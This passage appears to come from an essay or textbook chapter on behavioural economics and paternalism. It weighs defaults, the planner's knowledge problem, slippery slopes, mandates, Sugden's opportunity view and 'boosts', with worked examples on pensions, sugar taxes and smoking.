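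Disclosure answers the charge of deception if it comes early enough, and an employer willing to explain its default has little reason to wait. Michaelsen cites experiments in which people thought worse of whoever had set a default if they learned about it afterwards, but not if they were told beforehand.

### Choosing not to choose

Sunstein has a further reply to critics who say that defaults take decisions away from people. In his essay on the three camps, he distinguishes first-order agency, which people exercise when they choose, from second-order agency, which they exercise when they choose whether to choose. If people would prefer not to make a decision, he thinks we should be inclined to respect that preference "not because we are paternalistic but because we are not paternalistic." He had already used this idea against employers who require employees to choose. Here it becomes a defence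 of defaults, because an employee who doesn't want to think about pensions gets what she wants when somebody else picks the contribution.

The defence is convincing when people have said what they want. It covers the new employee who asks for a specialist to choose his pension, and two of Bovens's examples, a person who values a partner's nudging and one who takes a job at a company that openly describes itself as paternalistic. But automatic enrolment applies to staff whom nobody asked. Some who return no form are glad to leave the choice to the employer, others intend to look into it next month, and others don't know there was anything to decide. An employer who treats their silence as a wish not to choose is guessing what they would have said.

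Loewenstein's experiment gives some idea of how many people want others to decide for them, because the form also let people leave decisions to others. For the five treatments, between 21 and 29 percent did so on average, usually passing the decision to a relative or another person they had named, which is different from leaving it to whoever designed the form. Only 8 to 16 percent declined to choose the overall goal, so most participants wanted to set the aim themselves, even though many did not want to make the detailed medical decisions.

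The wish not to choose may also depend on context. About 28 percent of participants who were not told about the defaults in advance handed over the decisions on specific treatments, compared with about 22 percent of those who were. A planner who relies on a second-order preference may therefore still have to find out what it is and whether it is stable, just as with a preference for cake or fruit.

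An employer can use Sunstein's simplified active choosing to ask employees whether they want it to choose for them. People who want to be left alone must still tick a box, but this is a small burden, and the employer can then truthfully say it is choosing for them because they asked it to.

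## What planners know and what motivates them

An employer who offers to choose for its staff still has to choose well for those who accept. Even if people make mistakes and each has a true underlying preference, an actual pensions manager or health ministry may know less about them than they know about themselves, and care less about how things turn out.

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman doubt that planners can know enough to correct people's choices. They borrow an argument that Friedrich Hayek used against central planning in the 1930s and 1940s. Socialist economists had argued that a planner with full information about resources, technology and preferences could run an economy efficiently. Hayek answered that nobody could collect this information, because it exists only in pieces, in many people's minds. A factory owner, for example, knows roughly how far she can speed up production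 before morale suffers, but she couldn't explain it to a ministry that has only the industry's average costs.

### What the planner would have to know

Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, set out what a planner must find out before correcting anybody's choices. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, extended the list in a reply to Sunstein. The main items are:

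- People's true preferences, which their choices don't simply reveal, by the paternalist's own argument.
- The size of each bias. A tax that suits a strong bias is too high for a mild one, and economists' estimates of how heavily people discount the future vary enormously.
- How biases offset one another. Someone who gives too much weight to present effort will work too little on a project, but overconfidence about the results will make them work more. A person with both faults may do about the right amount until a planner cures one of them.
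- How people already correct themselves, for example by avoiding bars or having savings deducted from their pay.
- How much people differ in all these respects.

Even a careful experiment may not settle what people prefer. Rizzo and Whitman describe one by Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel, who told people how much they would save with a more fuel-efficient car. They put the savings in concrete terms, such as trips to Hawaii, and used a quiz to check that people understood. The information made no detectable difference to which cars people bought. Buyers may have cared more about legroom and acceleration than about fuel, or they may have distrusted the figures or forgotten them by the time they bought. A government that wants to correct car buyers needs to know which explanation is right, because buyers who simply cared more about other features made no mistake.

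Self-correction is easy for outsiders to miss. A woman who allows herself dessert only at weekends seems to break her diet every Saturday, although she is keeping to it. A planner's help may also replace the effort people would have made themselves. Rizzo and Whitman cite an experiment in which Ayelet Fishbach and Yaacov Trope offered students a useful test of their mental abilities at night, in some cases at one in the morning. Students who would get no money talked themselves into taking the test by rating it as more important, but those who would get $20 did not.

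Rizzo and Whitman go further and argue that self-control weakens with disuse, like a muscle, so a nudge about pensions might eventually affect someone's drinking. This claim is much less well supported. It relies on a theory of willpower as a limited resource, and when Martin Hagger and colleagues repeated a standard experiment on that theory in 23 laboratories for a 2016 study, they found almost no effect.

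### A sugar tax for a mixed population

A tax on sugary drinks shows how much the missing facts matter. In a study by Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman that Rizzo and Whitman cite, 15 percent of people were present-biased about healthy food and 7 percent were future-biased, meaning that they gave too little weight to the present. Suppose that the present-biased people overvalue a can by $1, the future-biased people undervalue it by $1, and everyone else judges it correctly. Suppose also that, as with Dora and Ben, everyone buys one can fewer a week for each extra dollar on the price, and that the government hands the revenue back.

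The best single tax equals the average error, weighted toward people whose purchases respond more to price. The table shows how this tax changes as the planner learns more.

| What the planner knows | Best tax per can |
|---|---|
| 15 percent of people overvalue the drink by $1 | 15 cents |
| Also, 7 percent undervalue it by $1 | 8 cents |
| Also, people who overvalue it respond only half as much to price | half a cent |
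| Also, a third of those people already limit themselves successfully | a subsidy of about 2 cents |

The third row has some support, since Rizzo and Whitman report that heavy drinkers respond less to price than moderate drinkers. If that row were true, a planner who knew only the first row and charged 15 cents would do net harm, because any tax more than twice the best one leaves people worse off overall than no tax. O'Donoghue and Rabin's result that a small tax on chips always helps depends on their model's assumption that nobody errs by eating too few.

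The example makes the problem look worse than it usually is, since it depends on overvaluing and undervaluing being equally large. Economists can also collect some of the missing information, as Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky did with their survey for the soda tax. But the numbers for saving are more troubling than those for food. In Stango and Zinman's sample, 29 percent of people were present-biased about money and 37 percent were future-biased. If that is typical, a policy that assumes people save too little because they are impatient gets the direction of the bias wrong more often than right.

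Sunstein answers that planners can learn from people who choose consistently, actively and with good information. Rizzo and Whitman object that such people differ from the rest in more than knowledge. Employees who understand pensions well tend to earn more, so they can more easily give up some pay now. Their choices are therefore a poor guide to what a cleaner on $20,000 would want if she understood pensions equally well. Goldin and Reck adjust for pay, age, sex and race, but this meets only part of the objection because, as Stango and Zinman found, biases vary more within such groups than between them.

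In a 2024 article, Sunstein also proposed "choice engines", which would use artificial intelligence to give each customer individual advice, such as which car or refrigerator would save them the most money. Customers would be free to ignore it. He concedes that companies could use the same tools to exploit people's ignorance and biases, and that the algorithms may themselves be biased. Choice engines would help most with facts about people's circumstances, such as how far they drive. They would help less with the first item on Rizzo and Whitman's list, because a record of Jane's purchases shows how often she buys cream cake but not whether buying it is a mistake.

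How much a planner needs to know also depends on what she plans to do. Rizzo and Whitman themselves say that more coercive measures need more evidence. Luke's doctor can send him reminders without measuring any bias, and an employer has to set some pension default however little she knows. The knowledge problem is much more serious for a government considering a new tax, because it could choose not to introduce one.

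### What officials gain from getting it right

A planner with good information still needs a reason to use it. Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, argues that people make fewer errors when they have more to lose, and that officials deciding for others lose little by being wrong. He cites evidence that uninsured shoppers search harder for cheap drugs, and that better-paid employees, who have more at stake, are less likely to accept a pension default.

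Glaeser's model compares a person and an official who can each spend effort to learn whether an activity such as smoking is worth its long-run harm. Suppose the harm exceeds the pleasure by $1,000, but both start out thinking there is only an even chance of this. Learning the truth is then worth $500 to the smoker. An official who gives the smoker's welfare a tenth of the weight the smoker gives it will act as if the truth were worth $50, and will stop looking sooner. Voters have even less reason to check. A voter who wildly overestimated their chance of deciding an election at 5 percent would still have only a twentieth of the smoker's incentive.

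The comparison leaves out scale, as Glaeser acknowledges. One official who studies pensions for 10,000 employees can justify months of work that no single employee could. Glaeser replies that this is an argument for publishing information, not for making people's decisions. But employees who put off reading their own contracts will probably put off reading a report too. He also limits his argument to false beliefs and leaves out self-control. That omission matters because an official who plans next month's menu isn't standing hungry in front of the cake, so planners are least likely to share the errors that temptation causes.

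Interest groups give officials reasons to decide badly. A pension provider that earns fees on members' balances will prefer a 6 percent default to a 3 percent one, whether or not the members can spare the money. Whitman expects milk producers to favour restrictions on soft drinks. Glaeser thinks officials are easier targets than consumers because there are fewer of them to persuade. He compares the $209 million that the whole US health sector spent on lobbying in 2000 with the $2.96 billion that one drug company, Pfizer, spent on advertising in a later year. He admits that these figures measure spending, not how much it takes to change a mind. They also show that companies spend heavily to persuade consumers, so we can't infer from them which group ends up more misled.

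Officials have biases too. Law & Liberty's *Free to Err?*, an essay critical of behavioural law and economics, quotes the judge Richard Posner asking whether regulators with the same cognitive limits as consumers should be "designing systems of consumer protection". Thaler answered that even "imperfect experts can help us achieve better outcomes", as imperfect judges help to enforce the law. The essay objects that what matters is how often each side errs and how serious the errors are, and that pointing to everyone's imperfection doesn't settle this. *Expert Paternalism*, a law review article, agrees with Thaler and concludes that experts decide better than laypeople even when they have similar biases. That seems likely for choosing an investment fund, where expertise consists of knowing about funds, but less likely for deciding how much Jane should enjoy her lunch.

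Sunstein concedes most of the charges against planners. In the article to which Rizzo and Whitman replied, he allowed that planners may see biases that don't exist, have bad incentives, yield to organised groups and be biased themselves. He still thinks a corrective response is "on the table". Rizzo and Whitman complain that he names each difficulty and then asks readers to assume it doesn't exist.

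Governments have tried to reduce official error by testing policies before adopting them. Britain set up the Behavioural Insights Team in the Cabinet Office in 2010. The team left the government in 2014 to become a partly state-owned company, and the charity Nesta took full ownership in 2021. In the United States, the White House's Social and Behavioral Sciences Team didn't outlast Barack Obama's presidency, but the Office of Evaluation Sciences, in another federal agency, went on running trials. Officials can use such trials to find out whether a letter changes what people do, and the effect is usually a percentage point or two. The trials rarely measure whether the people who responded are better off, so they are better at identifying nudges that have no effect than nudges that steer people toward the wrong choice.

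Glaeser worries that voters will notice bad nudges less than bad taxes. Anyone can look up the tax on a packet of cigarettes, but it is hard to tell when an official campaign has exaggerated the harms of smoking. A campaign that makes people ashamed of smoking also works like a tax on those who continue, except that it raises no revenue the government could return to them.

### How a nudge could lead to a ban

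Rizzo and Whitman also fear that mild policies will lead to harsh ones. In *Little Brother Is Watching You*, they claim only that a first step makes later steps more likely, not inevitable. A common reply is that we can do the right thing now and refuse to do the wrong thing later. Rizzo and Whitman answer that "we" may be different people by then, since legislatures change and the new members may not care about distinctions that mattered to the old ones.

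Whitman and Rizzo, in *Paternalist Slopes*, trace part of the slippery-slope danger to vague categories. People discount the future at a range of rates, which fall as they look further ahead, so there is no single patient rate for a government to enforce. Economists often reduce this range to one short-run and one long-run rate when they model present bias, which makes the long-run rate look like an obvious target. Without a single rate to aim for, a government could start with a modest tax on fat, justified by a modest standard of patience, and raise both together without reaching a natural stopping point.

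Framing then makes each small step look reasonable. Whitman argues this from behavioural economics itself in *The Rise of the New Paternalism*, the opening essay of a 2010 debate with Thaler and others. Buyers split about evenly between a cheap camera and a medium one, but more of them choose the medium one when the shop adds an expensive model. People like the middle option, and libertarian paternalists present their policies as the middle way between doing nothing and coercion. Once a government adopts a middle option, it becomes the new baseline, and a stricter policy becomes the new middle. Officials who share the public's short-sightedness will underrate the risk that policy keeps getting stricter in this way.

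Whitman gives the example of smoking. Banning it on aeroplanes once looked like the moderate position, then banning it in bars and restaurants did, and some cities have gone further. Glaeser traces the history from 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking was a health hazard. Congress required warnings in 1965 and 1969. Average consumption fell from 2,768 cigarettes a year per American in 1963 to 1,320 in 2004. Taxes changed little at first, but as fewer people smoked and more people disapproved, legislatures and courts increasingly taxed, fined and regulated smoking.

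The order of events fits the argument, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the bans. Growing evidence that smoking kills would have increased support for both. In his reply to Whitman, Thaler adds that most smoking bans protect other people from smoke and so aren't paternalistic. Whitman answers that customers who dislike smoke can choose another bar, and that he offered smoking only to show that such slides happen. The example is fair for that purpose, but it is weaker evidence about paternalism, because a slide that depends on harm to others wouldn't carry over to pensions or cake.

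Thaler offers Prohibition as a counterexample to the slippery slope, because Americans repealed it after 14 years and it didn't bring other paternalistic laws with it. Jonathan Klick, a law professor who took part in the debate, thinks it supports Whitman. The temperance movement began by asking people to pledge not to drink, went on to local and state bans, and ended with a national one. Each is partly right, since a voluntary campaign did lead to coercion but the coercion was later reversed. But the campaigners had often wanted people to stop drinking altogether, whereas someone who puts fruit at the front of a counter doesn't want people to give up the other foods entirely. Thaler also mentions that marijuana laws became milder over roughly the same period that smoking laws became stricter.

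Pensions are a better test, because Whitman made a prediction about them in 2010. He expected that once laws required employers to enrol their staff automatically, with a right to leave, the next middle position would be a plan that kept that right but raised contributions over time. After that would come enrolment that nobody could refuse. The first two steps have since happened in the United States, at least for most new plans, and Britain has raised its minimum default contribution. The increases also had a separate reason, since Madrian and Shea had found that people stayed at a default too low to provide much of a pension. Policy has moved in the direction Whitman expected, but so far neither country has taken away the right to leave, which Sunstein and Thaler require.

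Rizzo and Whitman see a slide toward mandates in Sunstein's writing. He and Thaler began with defaults and waivable terms, but by 2021 his leading example was a fuel economy mandate, and he was asking "why should we insist on freedom of choice?" if we know that people choose wrongly. But Sunstein's emphasis has changed more than his principles. He and Thaler had already said in their April 2003 draft that nothing in their argument ruled out denying freedom of choice in some circumstances.

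### Exit as a check on planners

Sunstein and Thaler rely on the right to opt out to prevent a slide into harsher policies. They add that anyone who fears such a slide is admitting that planners lack self-control, in which case other people probably lack it too. But if both groups lack self-control, that doesn't strengthen the argument for having one correct the other.

Private firms steer people too, often for profit. Even when no public planner influences shoppers, supermarkets still put sweets by the till. Whitman doesn't object to steering by firms, because a customer who dislikes one shop can try another, while most people have only one government. This difference matters, but less for employees, who can't easily change jobs because they dislike a pension form.

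Klick raises a more practical worry about relying on the right to opt out. When many people opt out, officials who believed in the policy may conclude that opting out was too easy. He thinks libertarian paternalists should say how they would keep officials from making it harder. Thaler answered mainly by describing his ideal, "one-click" paternalism, in which people can opt out with a single click.

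But planners can also learn from the people who leave a default. When most employees abandoned the 12 percent default, planners could tell that it was wrong for them without measuring their biases or asking about their debts. Because of inertia, a low number of departures is weak evidence that a default suits people, but a high number is strong evidence that it doesn't. Departures give planners a little of the scattered knowledge that Hayek thought they could never collect, provided that planners treat them as evidence about the default and not about the people who left.

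## Rival policies: mandates, wider opportunity and better skills

When people are free to leave a default, planners can learn from those who do. A law that removes the choice also removes this evidence, but several writers who accept the findings of behavioural economics think the loss is often justified. Others who accept the findings want neither nudges nor bans, and would instead widen people's opportunities or teach them to choose better.

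### Taking the option away

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly imagines a man about to swallow antifreeze he has mistaken for a sports drink. She would warn him and, if he refused to believe her, grab his arm. She thinks many ordinary choices resemble his, because people seriously harm themselves through errors in thinking. Where education fails, as she thinks it has with smoking, she wants the government to remove the option. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, raise required saving and limit how much people can borrow.

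Other philosophers allow paternalism only when a person acts involuntarily, lacks information or faces severe and immediate harm. Conly replies that all of these are matters of degree. A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet knows the risk but may never have pictured life after a brain injury, so it is unclear whether he counts as informed. A high enough tobacco tax can stop some people smoking as effectively as a ban. Since she finds no natural dividing line, she would decide each case by its costs and benefits, counting the feelings of the people under the law among the costs. She calls nudging "the worst of both worlds", because it manipulates people and still lets them smoke.

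The comparison with antifreeze works less well for smokers, because a smoker wants the cigarette, whereas the man doesn't want antifreeze at all. Conly thinks most smokers probably wish they didn't smoke, but a ban also binds the rest. Gerald Dworkin, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists people who knowingly put something else above their health, such as cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility. He also doubts that the state may punish people for being imprudent. Conly would act against manufacturers and importers of cigarettes, not smokers. Dworkin considers this an improvement, but points out that the state would still jail people for selling a product to willing buyers, on the ground that the buyers choose badly.

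A ban can also pass Conly's test without being the best policy. Suppose that 70 of every 100 smokers would each gain 10 if the government stopped them smoking, and the other 30 would each lose 15. A ban would produce a net gain of 700 − 450 = 250. A programme that helped 40 of the 70 to quit, and left everyone else alone, would produce 400. If it helped only 10, it would produce 100, and the ban would be better.

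The law professors Bubb and Pildes (2014), in *How Behavioral Economics Trims Its Sails and Why*, complain that behavioural economists often rule out mandates from the start instead of comparing them with other policies. They think it would be surprising if evidence that individual choice fails favoured only policies that preserve it. They also argue that many defaults are mandates in practice because so many people keep them, and that policymakers who assume people will rationally opt out therefore set defaults at the wrong level. This criticism fits a 3 percent pension default better than a 12 percent one, which most employees soon left.

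Sunstein (2014), in *Nudges vs. Shoves*, replies that mandates also have serious problems. One rule may not suit everyone, officials may know too little or serve powerful groups, and overriding people's freedom can insult their dignity. These problems are reasons to expect larger losses from a ban than its supporters estimate, but they aren't reasons against comparing costs and benefits. Sunstein accepts that very strong evidence can justify a ban, and mentions trans fats as a possible case. That case is easy because diners lose very little when a pastry is made with another fat. Smokers would lose much more from a ban on cigarettes, so agreement about trans fats doesn't carry over to them.

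### Individuals and systems

The psychologist Nick Chater and the economist George Loewenstein spent years designing nudges before they decided that the approach was a mistake. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), they distinguish the i-frame, in which people attribute a social problem to individual weakness and try to help individuals cope, from the s-frame, in which they attribute it to the system of rules and institutions and try to change that system.

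Behavioural economists often blame present bias for obesity, one of Chater and Loewenstein's examples, but the pair know of no evidence that present bias varies over time or between countries in a way that would explain the variation in obesity. People who migrate often take on the obesity rates of the place they move to. This is a good argument against present bias as an explanation of the trend, but it doesn't show that people now eat as much as they want to, since a constant weakness does more harm when food companies get better at exploiting it. Chater and Loewenstein agree that the weakness matters, and would use research on it to design regulation.

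They also argue that nudges draw support away from stronger policies. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) provides the most direct evidence, from six experiments on a nudge that enrols households in green energy by default. According to TABLE, an online platform on food policy, 70 percent of participants in the first survey supported a carbon tax when it was the only option. When the green default was also available, 55 percent supported the tax, alone or together with the nudge. When the survey was repeated, the figures were 72 and 63 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When participants learned how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax. So the nudge seems to have given people false hope, which a government could correct by being honest about the nudge's effect.

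Evidence from outside surveys is more mixed. Chater and Loewenstein cite a field experiment in Japan in which households that had to report their own energy-saving actions became less supportive of a carbon tax. They also cite a meta-analysis in which green behaviour slightly reduced people's support for green policies. But a 2025 study in Australia and Iran found that exposure to individual climate solutions did not reduce support for systemic ones. Nearly all of this research concerns pollution, which harms other people, so it is weak evidence about paternalistic policies. Someone who feels she has done her share for the climate may reason differently about her own pension.

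People who work in nudge units reply that they never meant to replace regulation. A British government report that informed the creation of the Behavioural Insights Team described behavioural science as a complement to conventional policy. On obesity, the team's staff say they used research on food cues to show officials that exercise alone wouldn't be enough. Thaler and Sunstein make a similar reply about pensions, where reforms have combined defaults with new legal duties on employers. Chater and Loewenstein accepted in 2022 that nudges can complement regulation and that many systemic policies fail, but the publisher of their book *It's on You* (2026) describes it as a case for rejecting nudge policies.

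A government can change the system without coercing the people it wants to help. In *From Nudging to Budging*, the policy scholar Oliver (2013) proposes using behavioural findings to decide where to regulate companies, openly and mainly where they harm others. A government could, for example, restrict how a lender advertises loans that appeal to present bias. That limits the lender's liberty for the borrower's sake, so Dworkin's worry about punishing suppliers applies here too, but it is easier to answer when the lender deliberately exploits the bias.

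### Opportunity for whatever people come to want

Conly and Sunstein both judge a policy by whether it makes people's lives go better. Robert Sugden sets this test aside in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He starts from the finding that people's preferences change with context and the argument, discussed above, that there is no rational self with consistent preferences underneath. If so, institutions can't be judged by how well they satisfy preferences, because there may be no settled preferences to satisfy.

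Sugden proposes opportunity as the standard instead. He thinks it is in each person's interest to be able to satisfy "any preferences she might come to have", whether or not they fit with the ones she has now. Suppose Joe would pay $4 for a slice of cake at the counter, and the baker can supply it for $2. An hour earlier, in front of a mirror, Joe would have refused it at any price. On Sugden's view, the chance to buy is good for Joe at both times because he can take it or leave it, so nobody has to decide which of his preferences is right.

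Sugden then shows that a competitive market gives people opportunities of this kind. Firms gain by offering whatever customers will pay for, so mutually beneficial trades tend to become available. Qizilbash (2021) explains in *Reconciling the liberal tradition in normative economics* that the argument serves the same purpose as the standard theorem about competitive markets without requiring consistent preferences. It assumes only that people always want more money.

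Finally, Sugden addresses his advice to citizens rather than to a planner. *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* (Collins 2018) quotes his comment on a sentence about pensions in *Nudge*, where Thaler and Sunstein say that "we" should try harder to help "them" get the decision right. Since few readers will ever design a pension plan but nearly all will have to save, Sugden thinks they would more naturally say that *they* should try harder to help *us*. He therefore writes as a contractarian, who recommends arrangements that each person would have reason to accept if everyone else accepted them too. When people ask what he would do about his morbidly obese fellow citizens, he answers that he is neither a benevolent autocrat nor an adviser to one.

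Sugden's theory still gives governments a substantial role. He supports rules that stop firms hiding their prices, so a printer company might have to show the combined cost of a printer and its cartridges. He accepts cooling-off periods where sellers press buyers to decide at once, and calorie counts on menus. A calorie rule hasn't failed if customers read the count and still order the burger. He also supports taxes that provide partial social insurance, because each person must be able to expect the market to benefit her, whatever her current position.

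Qizilbash tests Sugden's theory against the thinkers economists usually cite. Sugden takes his title from Mill, who described trading countries as sharing a "community of advantage". But Mill was a utilitarian who held that society "is not founded on a contract" and wanted people to judge as impartial spectators. Qizilbash still finds the link to Mill sound, because Mill also held that people who cooperate come to identify with one another's ends, and that individuals are the final judges of their own interests. Libertarian paternalism has a weaker link to Mill, since its standard for rational choice is more demanding than his.

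An opponent of nudging may not need Sugden's theory. In his paper on informed preferences, Qizilbash finds reasons to resist nudges even for people who measure welfare by such preferences. He guesses that Harsanyi, who accepted that measure, would have resisted nudges because he thought it better to live in a society that leaves people plenty of free choice in their personal lives.

Rawls is a harder case for Sugden, who says that a contractarian cannot be a paternalist. Rawls, himself a contractarian, asked which principles people would accept if they did not know their own talents, position or aims. He thought they would protect themselves against their own irrationality by letting others act for them in some circumstances. Qizilbash concludes that Sugden's claim holds only for his own kind of contract, in which people bargain from their actual situations and preferences. This seems right,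 and it weakens Sugden's theory as a general argument against paternalism. A reader who finds Rawls's starting point fairer need not accept Sugden's conclusion about nudges.

The theory has most difficulty with people who want help against their own impulses. Sugden considers a woman who resolves at New Year to drink less and then orders another glass of wine in a restaurant. He sees this as a change of mind, not the weak self-control that others see, because the traditions of New Year prompt her resolution just as the restaurant prompts her order. He makes an exception if she admits, in the restaurant, that the resolution is what she really wants. The exception matters for the gamblers who locked themselves out of their betting accounts. Buying a lock is a voluntary exchange, so Sugden can let firms sell it. But a lock works only if the firm refuses the gambler who begs for access at midnight,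 and that refusal takes away an opportunity to satisfy a preference he has come to have. Whoever enforces the lock has to put the preference he had that afternoon ahead of the one he has at midnight.

A libertarian paternalist can also object that Sugden's measure doesn't help an employer choose a pension default. The employer has to choose one, and its staff have almost the same opportunities whether they must opt in or opt out. Sugden could answer that the staff should decide by agreement, but that would suit a small firm better than a national pension system.

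### Teaching people to choose

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff propose "boosts", interventions that improve people's ability to make their own decisions. A boost can, for example, teach people to work out risks in whole numbers instead of percentages. Suppose a disease affects 1 percent of people, and a test detects it in 90 percent of those who have it but also gives a false alarm in 9 percent of those who don't. Many people conclude that a positive result means a 90 percent chance of illness. Someone who has learned the method pictures 1,000 people. Ten are ill, and nine of them test positive. Of the 990 who are healthy, about 89 also test positive. So only 9 of 98 positive results, or about one in eleven, come from people who are ill.

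A label could state that answer for one test, but the method also works for other tests. Sunstein reports that many people find it hard to tell boosts from educative nudges such as warnings. Supporters of boosts reply that they mean general skills, not facts about one product, though they also count as boosts "fact boxes", which set out the benefits and harms of a treatment in a standard form. The table compares a boost with the two most common nudges.

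| | Warning label | Default | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Reading it | None, unless the person wants to leave | Learning the skill, then remembering to use it |
| How long it works | While people see and heed it | While it stays in place, though people drift away from it | Possibly for years, if people practise |
| Whom it reaches | Buyers who read it | Everybody who makes no choice | People who take the training, in any decision where the skill applies |

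Whether skills last depends on what people learn. In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer found that people taught to turn percentages into whole numbers learned more, and retained it better, than people taught the formula from probability theory. Training against false news is less durable. Chater and Loewenstein describe a large study in which people who played a game about spotting false news became slightly better at it, but the study had no control group. In 2025 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published five better-controlled experiments with 11,759 people. They found that the effects of short texts and videos could last a month, that those of games seemed to fade faster, and that reminders helped.

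Financial education has a longer record. Daniel Fernandes, John Lynch and Richard Netemeyer found in a 2014 meta-analysis that it explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in people's financial behaviour, and that even long courses had negligible effects after 20 months. They suggested teaching people just before they make a particular decision. A 2022 meta-analysis of 76 randomised experiments by Tim Kaiser and colleagues found that financial education improves both knowledge and behaviour on average. This is better evidence on whether courses work at all, because it comes entirely from randomised trials. It does not establish how much people remember decades later, which matters when they are saving for a pension.

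The legal scholar Lauren Willis, whom Chater and Loewenstein quote, objects that financial education can do harm. When a government offers courses in place of regulation, people who end up in trouble appear to have only themselves to blame. Another objection is that courses take up people's time, whereas defaults, as Sunstein points out, save it. Both objections are strongest for decisions people make once. A skill that people use every week, such as reading a loan offer or a food label, makes up for the effort of learning it much sooner.

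Boosts also require a skill that can be improved. A patient who can turn "90 in 100 survive" into "10 in 100 die" is better protected against a misleading doctor. But that skill isn't enough for him to know which treatment to choose, or for a seller to know what her mug is worth.

### One pension, several policies

Retirement saving shows how far these programmes differ in practice. Australia once had lower retirement savings than the United States, but it then made saving nearly universal, required substantial contributions and prohibited withdrawals for almost any reason. Chater and Loewenstein report that it is now among the countries best prepared for retirement. The limits on withdrawals directly address a problem that weakens automatic enrolment in America, where workers cash out much of their savings when they change jobs. Chater and Loewenstein also argue that in Britain the employer's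 legal duty to provide a pension matters more than the opt-out, which they call a relatively minor detail.

Mandates have another advantage if employers design pensions badly. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2015) explains that employers who match contributions attract workers cheaply, partly at the expense of the short-sighted. Suppose a firm can spend an average of $42,000 per worker and offers a $2,400 match that half of them take. It can then pay everyone a salary of $40,800. Savers receive $43,200 in total and the others $40,800, which is $1,200 less than they would get without the match. Automatic enrolment would end this transfer, but the firm would have to find another $1,200 per worker or cut salaries. The firm therefore has a reason to set a low default or none, yet libertarian paternalists rely on the employer to choose well.

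Libertarian paternalists object that people harmed by a mandate cannot opt out. A compulsory 6 percent contribution would take $1,200 a year from a cleaner who earns $20,000 and needs the money for rent. If 6 percent were only the default, she could leave the plan, though not easily. The government could instead pay her contributions or make her employer pay them, but the employer might recover the cost through lower wages.

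Sugden may also favour some compulsory saving. He doubts that impatience is the main reason people save little, since nobody can foresee the economy or their own needs decades ahead. But he points out that people who reach old age without savings can still vote for the working population to support them. If many people expect this, those who save will pay for their own retirement and then for other people's. Each person therefore has reason to accept a rule that everyone must save enough for a minimum standard of living. This rule protects savers from other people's imprudence, so its justification is not paternalistic. The argument supports only that minimum, and above it Sugden would leave people to choose from a manageable list of plans with clear prices.

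A supporter of boosts would teach people to read a pension contract shortly before they have to sign one. This would greatly help the woman on $40,000 who saves 3 percent because she has never read about the matching payments, and she could use the skill again in her next job. It would help the cleaner much less, because he or she may understand the contract perfectly and have nothing left to save.
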